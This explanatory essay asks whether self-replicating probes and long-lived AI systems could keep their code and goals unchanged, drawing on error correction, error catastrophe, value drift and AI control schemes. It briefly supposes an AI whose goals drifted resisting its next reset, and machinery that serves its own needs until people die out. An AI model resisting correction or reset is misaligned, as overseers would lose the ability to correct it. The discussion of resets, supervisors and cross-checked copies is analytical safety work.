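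The instruction would also have to stay intact through all the copying. Shulman thought that comparing redundant copies and using error-correcting codes would make significant mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. Hanson accepted that patient colonists could keep a large share of the resources this way, but noted that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control to compete as aggressively as everyone else and only then change course. That patience might be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. Shulman later told Remmelt, a critic of the argument on an AI safety forum, that error-correcting codes do not cover every change that learning could cause.

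Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, extend the argument to institutions. They argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could preserve detailed values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Such an institution could store entire minds and start them up to judge new cases. Writing preserves much less, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, about a dilemma created by a new technology. The stored minds would be digital, so error correction would protect them like any other file.

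Errors can also occur while a computer is calculating. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a remedy that goes back to von Neumann's work in 1952. Engineers break the calculation into steps, perform each step on several pieces of hardware, and feed the most common result into the next step. The hardware that compares the results can fail too, so engineers duplicate it as well, in such a way that one failure spoils only one of the parallel results. To keep the overall chance of error constant over w steps, the hardware per step has to grow in proportion to log w. A calculation of a trillion steps therefore needs only about twice as much hardware per step as one of a million.

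The three authors add two conditions. The computer must store discrete symbols, since a continuous quantity can drift without ever becoming clearly wrong, and errors must be largely independent. The second condition fails if a meteor destroys the computer, and no error-correcting code can then recover the data. To protect against such events, they would keep copies in many places and replace any that are lost. They argue that large accidents are rare and usually easy to notice, so only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy every copy.

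### Why almost any agent would want it

An intelligent replicator could add error correction if its designers left it out. In a forum discussion of the paperclip maximiser, one participant argued that such a machine would protect its goal because losing the goal would mean fewer paperclips. Another objected that the machine might wrongly decide that research into cryptography would waste time it could spend making paperclips.

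On this view, error correction would be useful to almost any agent, whatever its goals, and an AI would need it long before it worried about them. Error-correcting codes take up a large part of every hard disk, and DVDs depend on them too, so a machine could hardly build advanced computers without learning the technique. Scribes checked their copies long before computers existed, and the genetic code is partly redundant. Ordinary codes are enough for accidental damage, and cryptography matters mainly against enemies.

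This argument is persuasive for agents that understand their own situation. It does not apply to a simple nanodevice, which has no goals to protect and only the safeguards its designers gave it. It also gives an agent no reason to undo a change in its goals that it has not noticed. Once an altered paperclip maker has started to value smaller paperclips, it protects that goal for the same reason it protected the old one.

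### A petabyte for a billion years

*AGI and Lock-in* cites Finnveden's calculation of how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) intact for a billion years. He used an error rate for computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. He assumed that the computer stores several copies of each bit, uses the majority value, and once a day resets any copy that disagrees.

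A billion years is 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so a single unprotected bit flips about 5.5 times on average. The chance that it never flips is e⁻⁵·⁵, or 0.4 per cent. Because a second flip undoes the first, each bit is about as likely to be wrong as right by the end.

With three copies, the majority becomes wrong only if two of them flip on the same day, and there are three possible pairs. With five copies, three must flip on the same day, and there are ten possible sets of three.

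| Copies of each bit | Chance of a wrong majority, per day | Chance over a billion years | Wrong bits expected in a petabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² = 6.8 × 10⁻²² | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 2 million |
| 5 | 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ = 3.4 × 10⁻³² | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 0.0001 |

With three copies, each bit is very likely to survive, but a petabyte has so many bits that about two million would still be wrong. With five copies, the whole petabyte has a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving without an error.

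Finnveden then allowed for accidents that destroy all the data at a site, such as an earthquake or someone deleting the wrong file. He supposed that each site has a 0.1 per cent chance per day of losing its data, or about one loss every three years, and that someone replaces the lost copy within a day. The chance that five sites all fail on the same day is (0.001)⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. Over a billion years this adds up to 0.04 per cent, which leaves a 99.96 per cent chance that at least one site has the data at all times. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

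The calculation depends heavily on daily repair. If the computer reset its bits once a month, the petabyte's chance of surviving intact would fall from 99.99 to about 91 per cent, and with one reset a year about 13 bits would be corrupted. The calculation also assumes a civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces worn-out hardware for a billion years. A probe between stars might have no spare parts for thousands of years at a time, though it could still compare and reset its bits. Finnveden's error rate is probably pessimistic, since he took it from ordinary memory not designed to last.

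### Copies that fail together

The most doubtful assumption is that copies fail independently. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, by Baker, Shah and colleagues, collects evidence that they often don't. In a six-month study of 368 disks at Berkeley, a single power cut accounted for 22 per cent of all machine restarts. Disks in one array often come from the same batch, so they are the same age and have the same firmware faults. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, a second centre across the river took over as planned, but chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching it, and it eventually could not keep running without them. If every copy is encrypted with the same key, losing that key makes them all useless.

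Baker and colleagues modelled two disks that hold the same data. Some faults are latent, meaning that nobody notices them until something reads the damaged part. Without regular checks, the pair had a 79 per cent chance of losing data within 50 years. Checking the disks three times a year reduced this to 0.8 per cent. They then added a correlation factor, α, which multiplies the expected time until the second disk fails once the first has failed. A value of 1 means that the failures are independent, and smaller values mean that the second tends to follow sooner. At α = 0.1, a value from earlier research, the chance of loss rose to 7.8 per cent. They considered this value cautious because α could plausibly be thousands of times smaller.

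For r copies, where each fails about once in a time V and repair takes a time R, their estimate of the average time until all are lost is

V × (αV/R)^(r − 1)

Finnveden's sites fail about once in 1,000 days and take a day to replace, so data held at five independent sites would last 10¹⁵ days on average. At α = 0.1, the average drops to 10¹¹ days, or about 270 million years, and the chance of lasting a billion years falls from 99.96 per cent to less than 3 per cent. Two more sites would make up for this moderate correlation and restore the average to 10¹⁵ days. But at α = 0.001, the correlation is too strong for extra sites to help, because the expression in brackets equals 1 and the average stays at 1,000 days however many sites there are.

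The five copies of each bit face the same problem. A fault that corrupts three of the five together once in ten trillion years would double Finnveden's 0.01 per cent risk. Testing could not rule out such a fault in a computer. The repair system itself might be the cause, and Baker and colleagues warn that faulty or hijacked repair software can introduce hidden damage.

Their main remedy is to use different hardware and software for different copies, and to keep the copies at distant sites under separate administrators. They praise the British Library for ensuring that no single administrator can affect more than one copy. Varying the hardware and software is difficult in a population of identical replicators, which by design share both and therefore have the same bugs. A designer could keep the description identical but store it in several kinds of memory and check it with independently written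 programs. Every machine would then have to build every kind of memory, but a flaw in one kind, or in one program, would be less likely to corrupt the whole population in the same way.

### Whether competitors would skimp

If redundancy takes a lot of resources, replicators without it might outcompete those that have it. A reader of Finnveden's calculation asked whether a civilisation that devoted 24 out of every 25 units of storage to redundancy would be at a serious disadvantage. Finnveden answered that it would be if it had to protect every bit it ever produced, but that it could protect a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers, with very few resources. If a probe's instructions about its purpose take up a billionth of its memory, as in Shulman's example, storing them 25 times takes up only another 24 billionths of the memory.

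He also suggested that stability might be an advantage in itself. Cancer rarely helps an animal survive, and random errors might leave a civilisation divided and easy to conquer. The reader wondered whether a civilisation without rivals might still accept some drift in its values to get ten times as much usable storage. Finnveden thought that a civilisation with modest wants would have resources to spare for safety, and that one with unlimited wants would guard its values carefully because it would still have most of its resources to gain in space. He acknowledged that a civilisation that cared much less about the distant future might not bother.

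The 25-fold figure is much higher than it needs to be. If each site used the spacecraft code instead of five copies of each bit, with the same flip rate and daily repair, a block would fail only when 17 of its 255 symbols went wrong on the same day. The chance of this happening anywhere in the petabyte over a billion years is about 10⁻¹¹⁸. Five sites would need 5.7 times the original storage instead of 25 times. The failure probability has no practical meaning, because shared faults are far more likely, but the calculation shows that storage is unlikely to be the main cost of keeping copies identical. Checking, repairing and maintaining enough variety in the hardware would probably cost more.

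It is harder to decide which files are crucial. A file that states a probe's purpose is of little use if an error elsewhere makes the probe ignore it, so the protection has to cover everything that reads the file and acts on it. Efficient codes can protect the entire description for perhaps 14 per cent more storage, so there is no need to choose. Remmelt raises a different objection, that designs which can alter their own code may become better at using resources and multiplying than designs which check for every change. One group that launched such probes might then overrun the rest. Remmelt leaves open whether the ability would give an advantage, and the objection is more about the value of flexibility than the resources that redundancy uses.

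### More copies and more deviants

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, asked how many copies something would need to have a chance of surviving for ever. Let μ be the probability that a copy is destroyed in a given period. If N copies fail independently, and survivors replace the lost ones, the probability of losing them all in one period is μᴺ. However small this probability is, a fixed number of copies will eventually all be lost in the same period.

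The number of copies therefore has to grow, but it can grow very slowly. The chance of surviving for ever is

(1 − μᴺ⁽¹⁾) × (1 − μᴺ⁽²⁾) × (1 − μᴺ⁽³⁾) × …

where N(t) is the number of copies in period t. As long as no single factor is zero, the product stays above zero if the risks μᴺ⁽ᵗ⁾ add up to a finite total. If N(t) is the logarithm of t to some base a, the risk in period t is t raised to the power log μ / log a. The sum of these risks is finite when the power is below −1, which means that a must be less than 1/μ. For example, if each copy has a 10 per cent chance of destruction per period, a must be less than 10. With a = 5, the formula requires about 9 copies after a million periods and about 17 after a trillion.

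Sandberg and Armstrong show that some correlation between the copies makes little difference as long as the risk of losing them all still approaches zero as their number grows. If there is a fixed risk of losing every copy at once, indefinite survival is impossible. They suggest using several independent systems to find and replace lost copies, and further systems to replace any of these that fail, but they expect the main threat in practice to be outside dangers that all the copies share. Eventually matter may become too unstable to store anything.

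Their result concerns the loss of information, which one good copy is enough to prevent. Keeping a population identical is harder because every copy must be good. If each act of copying has a probability p of producing an undetected deviant, n acts produce n × p deviants on average, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability rises as more copies are made, even though the extra copies protect against loss.

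The last generation in Ellery's calculation has 282 billion probes. With the description length and error rate assumed earlier, a majority vote among five copies of each bit would leave an error in one probe in 100 billion, or about three deviants in that generation. With seven copies of each bit, the expected number of deviants falls to about one ten-millionth. So while errors are independent, a small increase in redundancy keeps n × p low even if the number of probes grows enormously. But if a flaw in the voting machinery let an error through once in a trillion probes, the chance of at least one deviant would be about 25 per cent, and adding more copies of each bit would not reduce it.

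Error correction would also preserve any variant that got past it. A variant with its own altered checksum and redundant text would pass on its error as faithfully as the others pass on the original. This accuracy prevents the reversions that cancelled the variants' advantage in the Price equation example. Error correction within each machine therefore makes new variants rarer but more stable, and removing them requires comparing machines with each other or with a reference copy kept elsewhere. Such checks could affect whether the copies come into conflict.

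### Denying machines the capacity to evolve

Ellery and Eiben treat error correction as one of several safeguards. Ellery and Eiben discuss a self-replicating machine that would build factories and other structures on the Moon from local materials. If each machine made two more in every generation, 13 generations would yield about two million. They want this growth without the risk that the machines multiply out of control or change in form and function, so they consider six safeguards:

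- build all the machines in central factories, so that none can copy itself;
- supply sodium and chlorine only from Earth;
- supply tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium only from a central store at the lunar south pole;
- fix the settings of the machines' neural networks, so that they cannot learn while they work;
- let the machines receive messages but not send them to each other;
- protect their descriptions with error-correcting codes, so that they cannot evolve.

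They reject the first as impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication. For the last, they suggest storing five copies of each description, like the five computers on the Space Shuttle, and putting one error-correcting code inside another. The overhead of such protection rises steadily while the error rate falls exponentially. They also propose a counter that limits the number of generations, modelled on the limit on how often human cells divide, and would protect it with a majority vote. A working counter would cap n as well as reducing p.

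The proposed target is at most one error in 10¹⁵ bits. At that rate, the chance that a particular bit is wrong in at least one of a million machines is about one in a billion. But if each description had 10¹² bits, a million copies would contain about 1,000 errors in total. The acceptable error rate therefore depends on the description's length as well as the population's size, and a long description would need a much stricter target.

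Ellery and Eiben admit that the codes may only slow evolution. They think that a growing population of self-replicating machines will inevitably diverge, and that copying errors will appear sooner or later if it grows past the limit on generations. Preventing learning is also difficult, because the machines' circuits vary slightly when made and may need adjustment afterwards. Ellery and Eiben doubt that full control is possible, and consider partial control more dangerous than none because it gives an illusion of control.

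This is why they keep the two supply limits as a final safeguard. A copy error might disable a generation counter, but the altered machine would still need sodium and chlorine to make magnets, silicone and other parts, and the Moon has very little of either. A supply limit and an error-correcting code are unlikely to fail for the same reason, which is the kind of independence Baker and colleagues recommend. Ellery and Eiben note, however, that withholding salt would not work on Mars.

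## The view that correcting stored code is not enough

A replicator's descendants could still go wrong even if error correction kept every bit of its code intact. Machinery has to read the code and build from it, and no machinery is perfectly precise. The main risk from this imprecision is that a line of copies breaks down. An intelligent replicator also learns, so two copies with the same stored code may come to behave differently. Learning could change what copies try to do even when they work properly.

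### Machines that build worse machines

The worry about machinery comes from cell biology. Ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, contain proteins themselves, so each generation of ribosomes depends on the one before. In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel pointed out that an inaccurate ribosome would put mistakes into new ribosomes, which might then make even more mistakes. A cell's protein-making could collapse this way even if its DNA stayed perfect. Biologists call this an error catastrophe.

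Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that self-replicating probes face the same danger. Each probe's machines cut, weld and weigh with limited accuracy, and they also make the machines that will do these jobs for the next probe. Quality can therefore decline even if no bit changes in the probes' computers, and checksums on the code would not detect the decline.

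Kowald admits that nobody knows enough about self-replicating machines to model this realistically, so he offers a toy model. Let S(n) be how well a probe in generation n works, as a fraction of a perfect one. Each replication keeps a fraction q of the parent's quality, so

S(n) = qⁿ

A worse probe takes longer to copy itself, and below a critical quality S_d it cannot do so at all. The replication time is

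T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where k sets the overall speed. Kowald chose q = 0.95, S_d = 0.1 and k = 425 years, which makes the first replication take 425 / (0.95 − 0.1) = 500 years. He also assumed that stars are 5 light years apart and that probes travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light, so each flight takes another 500 years.

By the 20th generation, quality falls to 36 per cent and replication takes about 1,600 years. By the 40th, quality is 13 per cent and replication takes about 15,000 years. The 44th generation takes about 91,000 years, and a 45th is impossible because its quality, 0.95⁴⁵, would be just below 0.1. The expansion slows from the start and stops just short of 225 light years, in a galaxy about 100,000 light years across.

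This distance depends on the 5 per cent loss, which is only an illustration. The number of generations before breakdown is roughly 2.3 / (1 − q), so a loss of 1 per cent gives a limit of about 1,150 light years, and a loss of 0.01 per cent gives about 115,000, enough to cross the Galaxy. The distance also assumes short hops. Ellery's 24 generations of probes would all work in Kowald's model. With hops of about 1,140 light years, 44 hops would cover 50,000 light years, but at Kowald's speed each hop would take about 114,000 years, and the probe would age on the way.

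### The accuracy threshold

Kowald himself points out the toy model's obvious flaw, which is that any loss, however small, ends in breakdown. This need not happen in cells. In mathematical models of protein-making from the 1970s, errors increase from generation to generation until the process collapses if the ribosomes' accuracy is below a critical threshold. Above that threshold, where living cells normally operate, the error rate settles at a steady level and the line can continue indefinitely.

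A made-up rule shows how a threshold can arise. Suppose that a flawless parent gives its offspring a fault rate of a, and that a parent with a fault rate of e adds 10e² to this, because faults do most of their harm in combination. The fault rate then settles if a is no more than 2.5 per cent, and keeps rising if a is higher. With a at 2 per cent, the rate over successive generations is 2, 2.4 and 2.6 per cent, and it settles at 2.8. With a at 3 per cent, the rate goes from 3 to 3.9 to 4.5 per cent, passes 10 per cent in the tenth generation and 50 per cent in the thirteenth, and after that nothing works.

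The fault rate can level off because each parent builds its offspring from the stored description rather than by copying its own body. A parent's faults affect its offspring only if they make its tools less accurate, and many faults, such as a dent in a drill's casing, don't.

An error catastrophe therefore differs from the error threshold that the chemist Manfred Eigen described in 1971. Eigen's threshold is the rate of copy errors above which selection can no longer preserve the information in the description. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay on how a machine can check its own checking equipment, treats Kowald's argument as an application of Eigen's. It assumes a probe with a million specifications and calculates that no more than about one in 1.4 million could slip out of tolerance per generation. But Eigen's formula assumes that offspring inherit errors, as they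 do when a symbol is miscopied. Offspring do not inherit an oversized gear if the parent's tools are sound and its description is intact, so the estimate is probably too strict for most physical parts.

### Whether builders would accept the decay

Kowald accepts that accurate probes may be possible, but thinks nobody would want them. He expects probes to develop from mining machines. Once a machine can build telescopes and power stations at another star, its owners need only add the right blueprints for it to copy itself. But the further away a star is, the less they gain by reaching it. It poses less of a military threat, it adds less to what they already know from other stars, and they have to wait too long for the results. He notes that the longest-lived animals reach 100 to 200 years, and estimates that people who did not age would still live only about 1,000 years on average, because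 of disease and accidents. He therefore takes a few thousand years as a generous limit on the lifespans of probe builders.

Higher accuracy also slows replication, because the probe has to reject more parts and build more inspection equipment. Very low accuracy slows it too, because poorly made tools don't work well. Replication is fastest at an intermediate accuracy, which Kowald places below the threshold. Builders might want slightly more accuracy than that, because otherwise the next generation could be sterile, but he expects them to stop short of the threshold.

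His model can be used to check how much this depends on the builders' patience. The last column of the table gives the replication time at which probes that never deteriorate would arrive no later than probes that lose 5 per cent per generation.

| Distance (light years) | Years with 5 per cent loss | Years with no loss, at 500 years per replication | Break-even replication time without loss |
|---|---|---|---|
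| 15 | 3,090 | 3,000 | 530 years |
| 100 | 29,000 | 20,000 | 950 years |
| 200 | 143,500 | 40,000 | 3,090 years |

Builders who care only about the nearest 15 light years should choose more accurate probes only if the added accuracy slows replication by less than 6 per cent. Builders who want to reach 200 light years would do better with accurate probes even if each took six times as long to build. Kowald is therefore right about impatient builders, but a long-lived AI may not be impatient. The institutions described in *AGI and Lock-in*, which could pursue a goal for millions of years, would have good reason to choose accuracy.

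Kowald also drew his curve of the time needed for each level of accuracy without data. Reducing accuracy saves builders time if the curve is already rising at the threshold, but he does not show that it is. If poor tools slowed even the first replication enough, the fastest design would be one that never breaks down.

The argument can explain why no probes have reached us only if it holds for every civilisation, a weakness it shares with Sagan and Newman's, and for every probe. If some lines of probes copied themselves more accurately than others, they would keep spreading after the rest had stopped, and selection would favour accuracy without any builder planning it.

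### Faults that copy themselves

Kowald's decay is a general loss of quality, but a particular fault might also reproduce itself. In *Nanodebugging*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2000) thought that enough error-checking should stop nanomachines from evolving through errors in their code, but he worried about a mechanical version of prions, the misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A defect in one of a machine's rods might cause the same defect in the rods it makes. Freitas and Merkle quote a similar warning from Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, that a construction error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error, even though the blueprint has not changed.

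Such a fault is an exception to the rule that offspring inherit only changes in the description. It is not easy to produce, because the faulty part has to help make the same part in the offspring, keep working, and cause the same fault each time. If a bent arm bends the next arm at a random angle, it adds to the general decay but gives selection nothing stable to act on.

A self-copying fault spreads only if its advantage outweighs the rate at which it is lost in copying. Yudkowsky's example in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* is an arm that fails to grab one carbon atom, which cuts the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. If the original machines keep working, this fault becomes less common relative to sound machines when more than about one in 70 million of the faulty machines' new copies lacks it. Digital text can easily be copied that reliably, but a mechanical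 fault would seldom be. A fault that cut the copying time by 7 per cent could still spread if one in eleven new copies lacked it.

Freitas and Merkle also quote Yudkowsky on how engineers could prevent this. They could check a design for likely small changes that would leave it working. He expects few such changes in a machine designed by people, because its precise patterns break easily. Living things are different because they descend from a long line of ancestors that survived small changes. No checksum would reveal a misshapen arm, so the replicator would have to measure the arm to find the fault.

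### Calibration and ageing materials

Measuring instruments can pass on errors too. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* describes a parent whose length sensor is wrong by 1 per cent. If the parent uses that sensor to calibrate its offspring's, the offspring will make every part 1 per cent too long or too short, and its sensor will show no error. Comparing the two sensors would not reveal the problem, because they agree.

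Suppose each generation adds a new calibration error of 0.1 per cent. If these errors are equally likely to go either way, the total is typically about 1 per cent after 100 generations and 10 per cent after 10,000. If they always go the same way, the total reaches 10 per cent after 100 generations. The essay suggests that a gear 1 per cent too large might still work, while one 10 per cent too large might not mesh with its neighbours.

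*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* recommends calibrating against natural standards instead of the parent. Atoms of a given element emit light at the same wavelengths everywhere, and the atoms in a given crystal have a fixed spacing. Probes would not have to carry a copy of these standards, and accidents could not damage them. Each generation would still make its own error of 0.1 per cent, but it would not inherit its ancestors' errors.

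This removes the accumulated error in units of measurement, but the replicator still has to build an instrument that can read the wavelengths. It also has to make materials of the right quality. Chips need silicon that is 99.9999999 per cent pure, and a few parts per billion of the wrong element can ruin them. The equipment that tests for impurities needs testing too, as does the equipment used to test it. The essay's answer is to add layers of checking, which is von Neumann's remedy for faulty hardware. The extra layers help if the error rate starts low enough. For example, if each layer turns an error rate ε into 10ε², a rate of 1 per cent falls to 0.1 per cent, then 0.001 per cent, then one in a billion. If the rate starts above 10 per cent, each layer makes it worse.

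In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), the metallurgist Peter Marinko doubts that a probe could make everything it needs. He points out that a furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, which has to come from another furnace. A 1980 NASA study assumed that a replicator could make 90 to 96 per cent of its own parts and bring the rest from home. Marinko replies that the missing few per cent are the hardest to make: chips, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. A replicator also needs sensors for calibration, so a shortage of good ones would affect the quality of everything else.

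He is equally sceptical about long journeys. We have almost no experience of machines older than about 50 years, and the Voyager spacecraft have lasted that long partly because engineers have switched instruments off. Over thousands of years, radiation makes metals brittle, atoms diffuse across solder joints, and thin whiskers of tin or zinc grow from surfaces and can cause short circuits. The repair equipment also ages. Taking fewer, longer hops to avoid Kowald's decay is therefore risky, because a probe that copies itself less often has to survive longer between copies.

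Readers of Marinko's article answered some of these points. Some asteroids contain metallic iron and nickel, others contain organic compounds that might supply insulation, and a shell of ice would protect a probe from radiation. One reader suggested a factory ship that travels from star to star and releases probes that cannot copy themselves. This would be slower but would greatly reduce the number of generations. Marinko says that physics does not forbid self-replicating probes, but he asks for a worked-out manufacturing process. Until someone provides one, nobody can say how accurately such a machine would copy itself.

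If he and Kowald are right, physical errors are more likely to stop a line from reproducing than to split it into rival lines. Their arguments apply much less to software. A program that copies itself onto existing computers relies on chip factories that people run, so a fault in one computer does not make the next one worse.

### Changes that come from learning

A replicator with sound machinery and error-free code may still change because it learns. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but does not prevent correctly run programs from producing unexpected results. An AI that acts in the world has to learn new facts and new ways of dealing with local conditions. If this learning also changes its goals, an error-correcting code can't detect the change, because no bit has been corrupted.

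Ellery and Eiben recognise this when they propose fixed neural-network settings for lunar machines in addition to error-correcting codes. Fixed settings are practical only for machines that meet few surprises. A probe that must build a factory from whatever it finds at an unknown star will probably need to learn.

A replicator's offspring inherit what it has learned only if it copies its current state. If it always copies the description it received from its parent, its offspring start afresh and anything it has learned is lost with it, like damage to the body in von Neumann's scheme. Copying the current state saves the offspring from having to learn everything again, which is particularly useful if they will work in similar conditions, but it also passes on any change in the replicator's goals. The replicator could calculate a new checksum and protect the new state perfectly, but the changed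 goals would then pass the check along with everything else.

*AGI and Lock-in* examines why people's goals change to see which causes would also affect an AI. People's goals change with hunger, age, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Evolution probably favoured some of this flexibility because it helped our ancestors reproduce. Designers who understood how training shapes an AI's goals could leave much of it out, but an AI that has to understand a changing world still needs new information.

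### Goals stored apart from the rest of a mind

How serious value drift is depends on whether an AI can keep its goals separate from what it learns. If it had an explicit utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome, learning would change its beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes, but not the scores. The designers could then treat value drift as an ordinary storage problem by putting the rule in its own file, storing that file redundantly, and treating any change to it as an error.

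According to *AGI and Lock-in*, human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking that change with experience, rather than stored separately. If an AI's values are like that, they can't be protected as a separate file. Freezing the whole mind would keep its values but also stop it learning, and if it goes on learning, nobody can be sure that its values will survive. Language models are closer to this case, since training stores their knowledge and tendencies in the same set of numbers.

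Even a separate file would not remove the problem entirely, because a goal refers to concepts that are stored elsewhere. Suppose a machine's file contains the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and the machine has learned from examples what a paperclip is. After centuries of new materials and designs, its concept of a paperclip might include a microscopic loop of wire that holds nothing. The machine would then be doing something its designers never wanted, even though the file had not changed. *AGI and Lock-in* describes such shifts as especially difficult to handle.

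A designer could store the original concept with the goal, along with the examples that taught it. But this enlarges the protected part of the mind, which may also have to include related concepts. The concept of a paperclip, for example, may depend on the concepts of paper, holding and use. For a goal such as preserving democracy, the protected part might include most of what the AI knows about people. Goals therefore differ in how fully they can be separated from the rest of the mind, and separation is easiest for goals that refer to simple, stable things.

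### Ellen and Landry's argument

Remmelt Ellen, who writes as Remmelt, and his mentor Forrest Landry think that learning defeats error correction altogether. They have in mind an AI that no longer needs people because it runs its own mines, power stations and chip factories. They regard such a system as a population even if it acts as a single agent, since it has many parts with different code and has to keep replacing them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

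1. The system keeps learning, so its code keeps changing. Its hardware changes too, because parts wear out and the replacements are never exactly the same.
2. Some changes happen to affect the surroundings in ways that help the changed code or parts to last or multiply. These become more common, whether or not the system intended it.
3. To prevent this, a controller would have to detect such effects, work out where they lead, compare the results with some standard and correct them.
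4. No controller can do this for all effects. It can measure and simulate only a small part of what the components do, and every added component can interact with all the others.
5. The effects that escape correction gradually make the world more suitable for the machinery. Machines tolerate temperatures and chemicals that would kill people, and making their parts requires some of these, so people eventually die out.

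They call this substrate-needs convergence. The substrate is the material a system is made of, and they claim that any self-sustaining machinery will come to serve the needs of its own material, whatever goals it started with.

On this view, it is hard to define errors as well as to find them. A flipped bit is an error because an earlier copy has the correct value. A program's output is harder to judge because the same sentence may be harmless in one context and dangerous in another. A neural network can behave well until a rare input makes it misbehave, and in some cases no practical amount of computation would find that input in advance. When an entire industrial system is redesigning itself, its earlier versions don't determine what it should look like, because there are good reasons for it to change.

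This is persuasive for checksums and reference copies. But Landry also claims that every method of keeping an AI to its goals is a form of error correction, and so has the same limits. That uses the term too broadly. Error-correcting codes recover an original text, whereas a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without recording how the air was arranged before or tracking its molecules. A controller might similarly keep the air breathable by measuring it and shutting down factories that pollute it. It would have to recognise the outcomes that matter, which could be very difficult, but it would not have to follow every effect of every component.

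### The missing rates

Remmelt and Landry reply that selection works through the effects that the controller fails to measure. How much this matters depends on how fast it happens. One reader said that the second law of thermodynamics also makes human extinction inevitable, but it would be odd to say so without mentioning the timescale. He expected the selection pressures to be so weak, and a superintelligent AI so good at removing errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the Sun destroys the Earth.

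Remmelt suggested a limit of a few hundred years. He supported this by noting that technology's energy use has grown exponentially for about 1,000 years. If this continues, he argued, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. But a civilisation with perfectly stable code would face the same heat if its energy use kept growing at that rate, so the figure does not measure how fast an AI's code or goals would change. He acknowledges he has not calculated the rates for autonomous AI.

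He also argues that anyone who rules out evolution has to assume that not one of quadrillions of variants has any advantage. That would be a strange assumption, but it isn't necessary, because the advantages could be as small as that of Yudkowsky's missing carbon atom. Remmelt objects that an advantage is never constant, because the same code can help in one setting and do harm in another. He adds that learning produces better variants than random errors do, and that software can spread through existing hardware without waiting for a new machine. These are good reasons to expect faster evolution than in animals, but they don't establish how much faster, and a variant whose effect changes with its setting may spread more slowly than one with a constant advantage.

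A controller also doesn't have to catch every harmful variant. Suppose a variant becomes 1 per cent more common each time the system replaces its parts, while the controller removes 2 per cent of the cases. The variant then shrinks by about 1 per cent per round, even though the controller misses 98 per cent of it. If the variant instead becomes 10 per cent more common each round, it grows despite the controller. So the argument needs estimates of how often learning produces such variants, how fast they spread and how often the system removes them. Without those estimates, a controller's inability to track all effects does not show that it will fail.

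Another critic similarly argued that we can easily imagine simple worlds in which a controller keeps everything in order. If control is impossible in our world, something about it must prevent every mind, however capable, from doing the same. Remmelt answers that selection acts on all physical effects, while control acts only on the few that the controller can sense and influence. That is true, but most physical effects make no difference to which parts survive.

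### A fixed judge for later changes

Remmelt criticised Carl Shulman's picture of probes that use error correction to keep their purpose while they cross the universe. Shulman replied that the criticism overstated what the error-correcting codes were for. He said they allow the same programs to remain available for eons and to assess later changes, with various amounts of learning of their own. He added that learned changes, which the codes do not fully cover, could be stable for other reasons, whether the result was good or terrible, but he did not give those reasons in that reply.

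Remmelt saw a contradiction in this. A probe that can adapt to unknown star systems must keep writing new code, and comparing that code with the original will only show that it is different. But Shulman's evaluator could judge whether new code serves the original purpose instead of comparing it line by line. A probe could keep its original mind unchanged in storage and wake it to review each new design a factory proposed. The main difficulty is that a mind from the first generation may not be able to understand a design from the thousandth, and teaching it enough to understand may change its judgement.

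Landry also thought nothing guaranteed that the instruction to expand first and create happy lives later would last through the long expansion, or that the probes would recognise when to carry it out. He thought a proper specification of such a goal could not be small. He compared the instruction to one person in an auditorium trying to direct 100,000 others who are all shouting at each other.

Error correction largely answers the doubt about whether the text would last. The other doubts are more serious. Shulman partly answered them in the original proposal by suggesting that the probes might simply obey later orders that followed behind the frontier, so they would not need a detailed specification. They would still have to recognise genuine orders and remain willing to obey. The auditorium comparison, which treats an instruction as one voice in a crowd, is less convincing, because a few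 lines of code can control a very large program if its designers build it around them.

One of Remmelt's readers proposed a fixed, autonomous core along these lines, with built-in goals and redundantly stored code. It would direct other systems that could learn and change but not act independently. The core would face the same choice as Shulman's judge, since it would have to learn enough to supervise systems that know more than it does.

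To avoid this, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests letting the core learn what it needs for one decision and then returning it to its original state. Suppose that experience gives an AI a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a change in its goals. After 1,000 years without a reset, the chance that they have changed at least once is 63 per cent. If the institution resets the AI every year, the chance that its goals are changed at any given moment is at most 0.1 per cent. A reset erases what the AI has learned, so AIs that need long experience would work under supervisors with less of it. These supervisors might not understand every action, but they could block a catastrophic one. Supervision is also useful because an AI whose goals had changed might try to prevent its next reset.

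For important decisions, the institution could wake several copies of the original mind and present the evidence to each in a different order. If their conclusions depend on the order, something other than the evidence has influenced them. A majority vote among the copies would remove random changes of mind, but not a change that the evidence causes in all of them. To detect that kind of change, a copy that has not seen the evidence could question those that have. If it strongly rejects their conclusion, they may have drifted, or they may have learned something. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that there may be no clear way to tell which, and suggests that a very cautious institution could avoid the subject and settle for a safe but inferior decision. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy or even technological progress.

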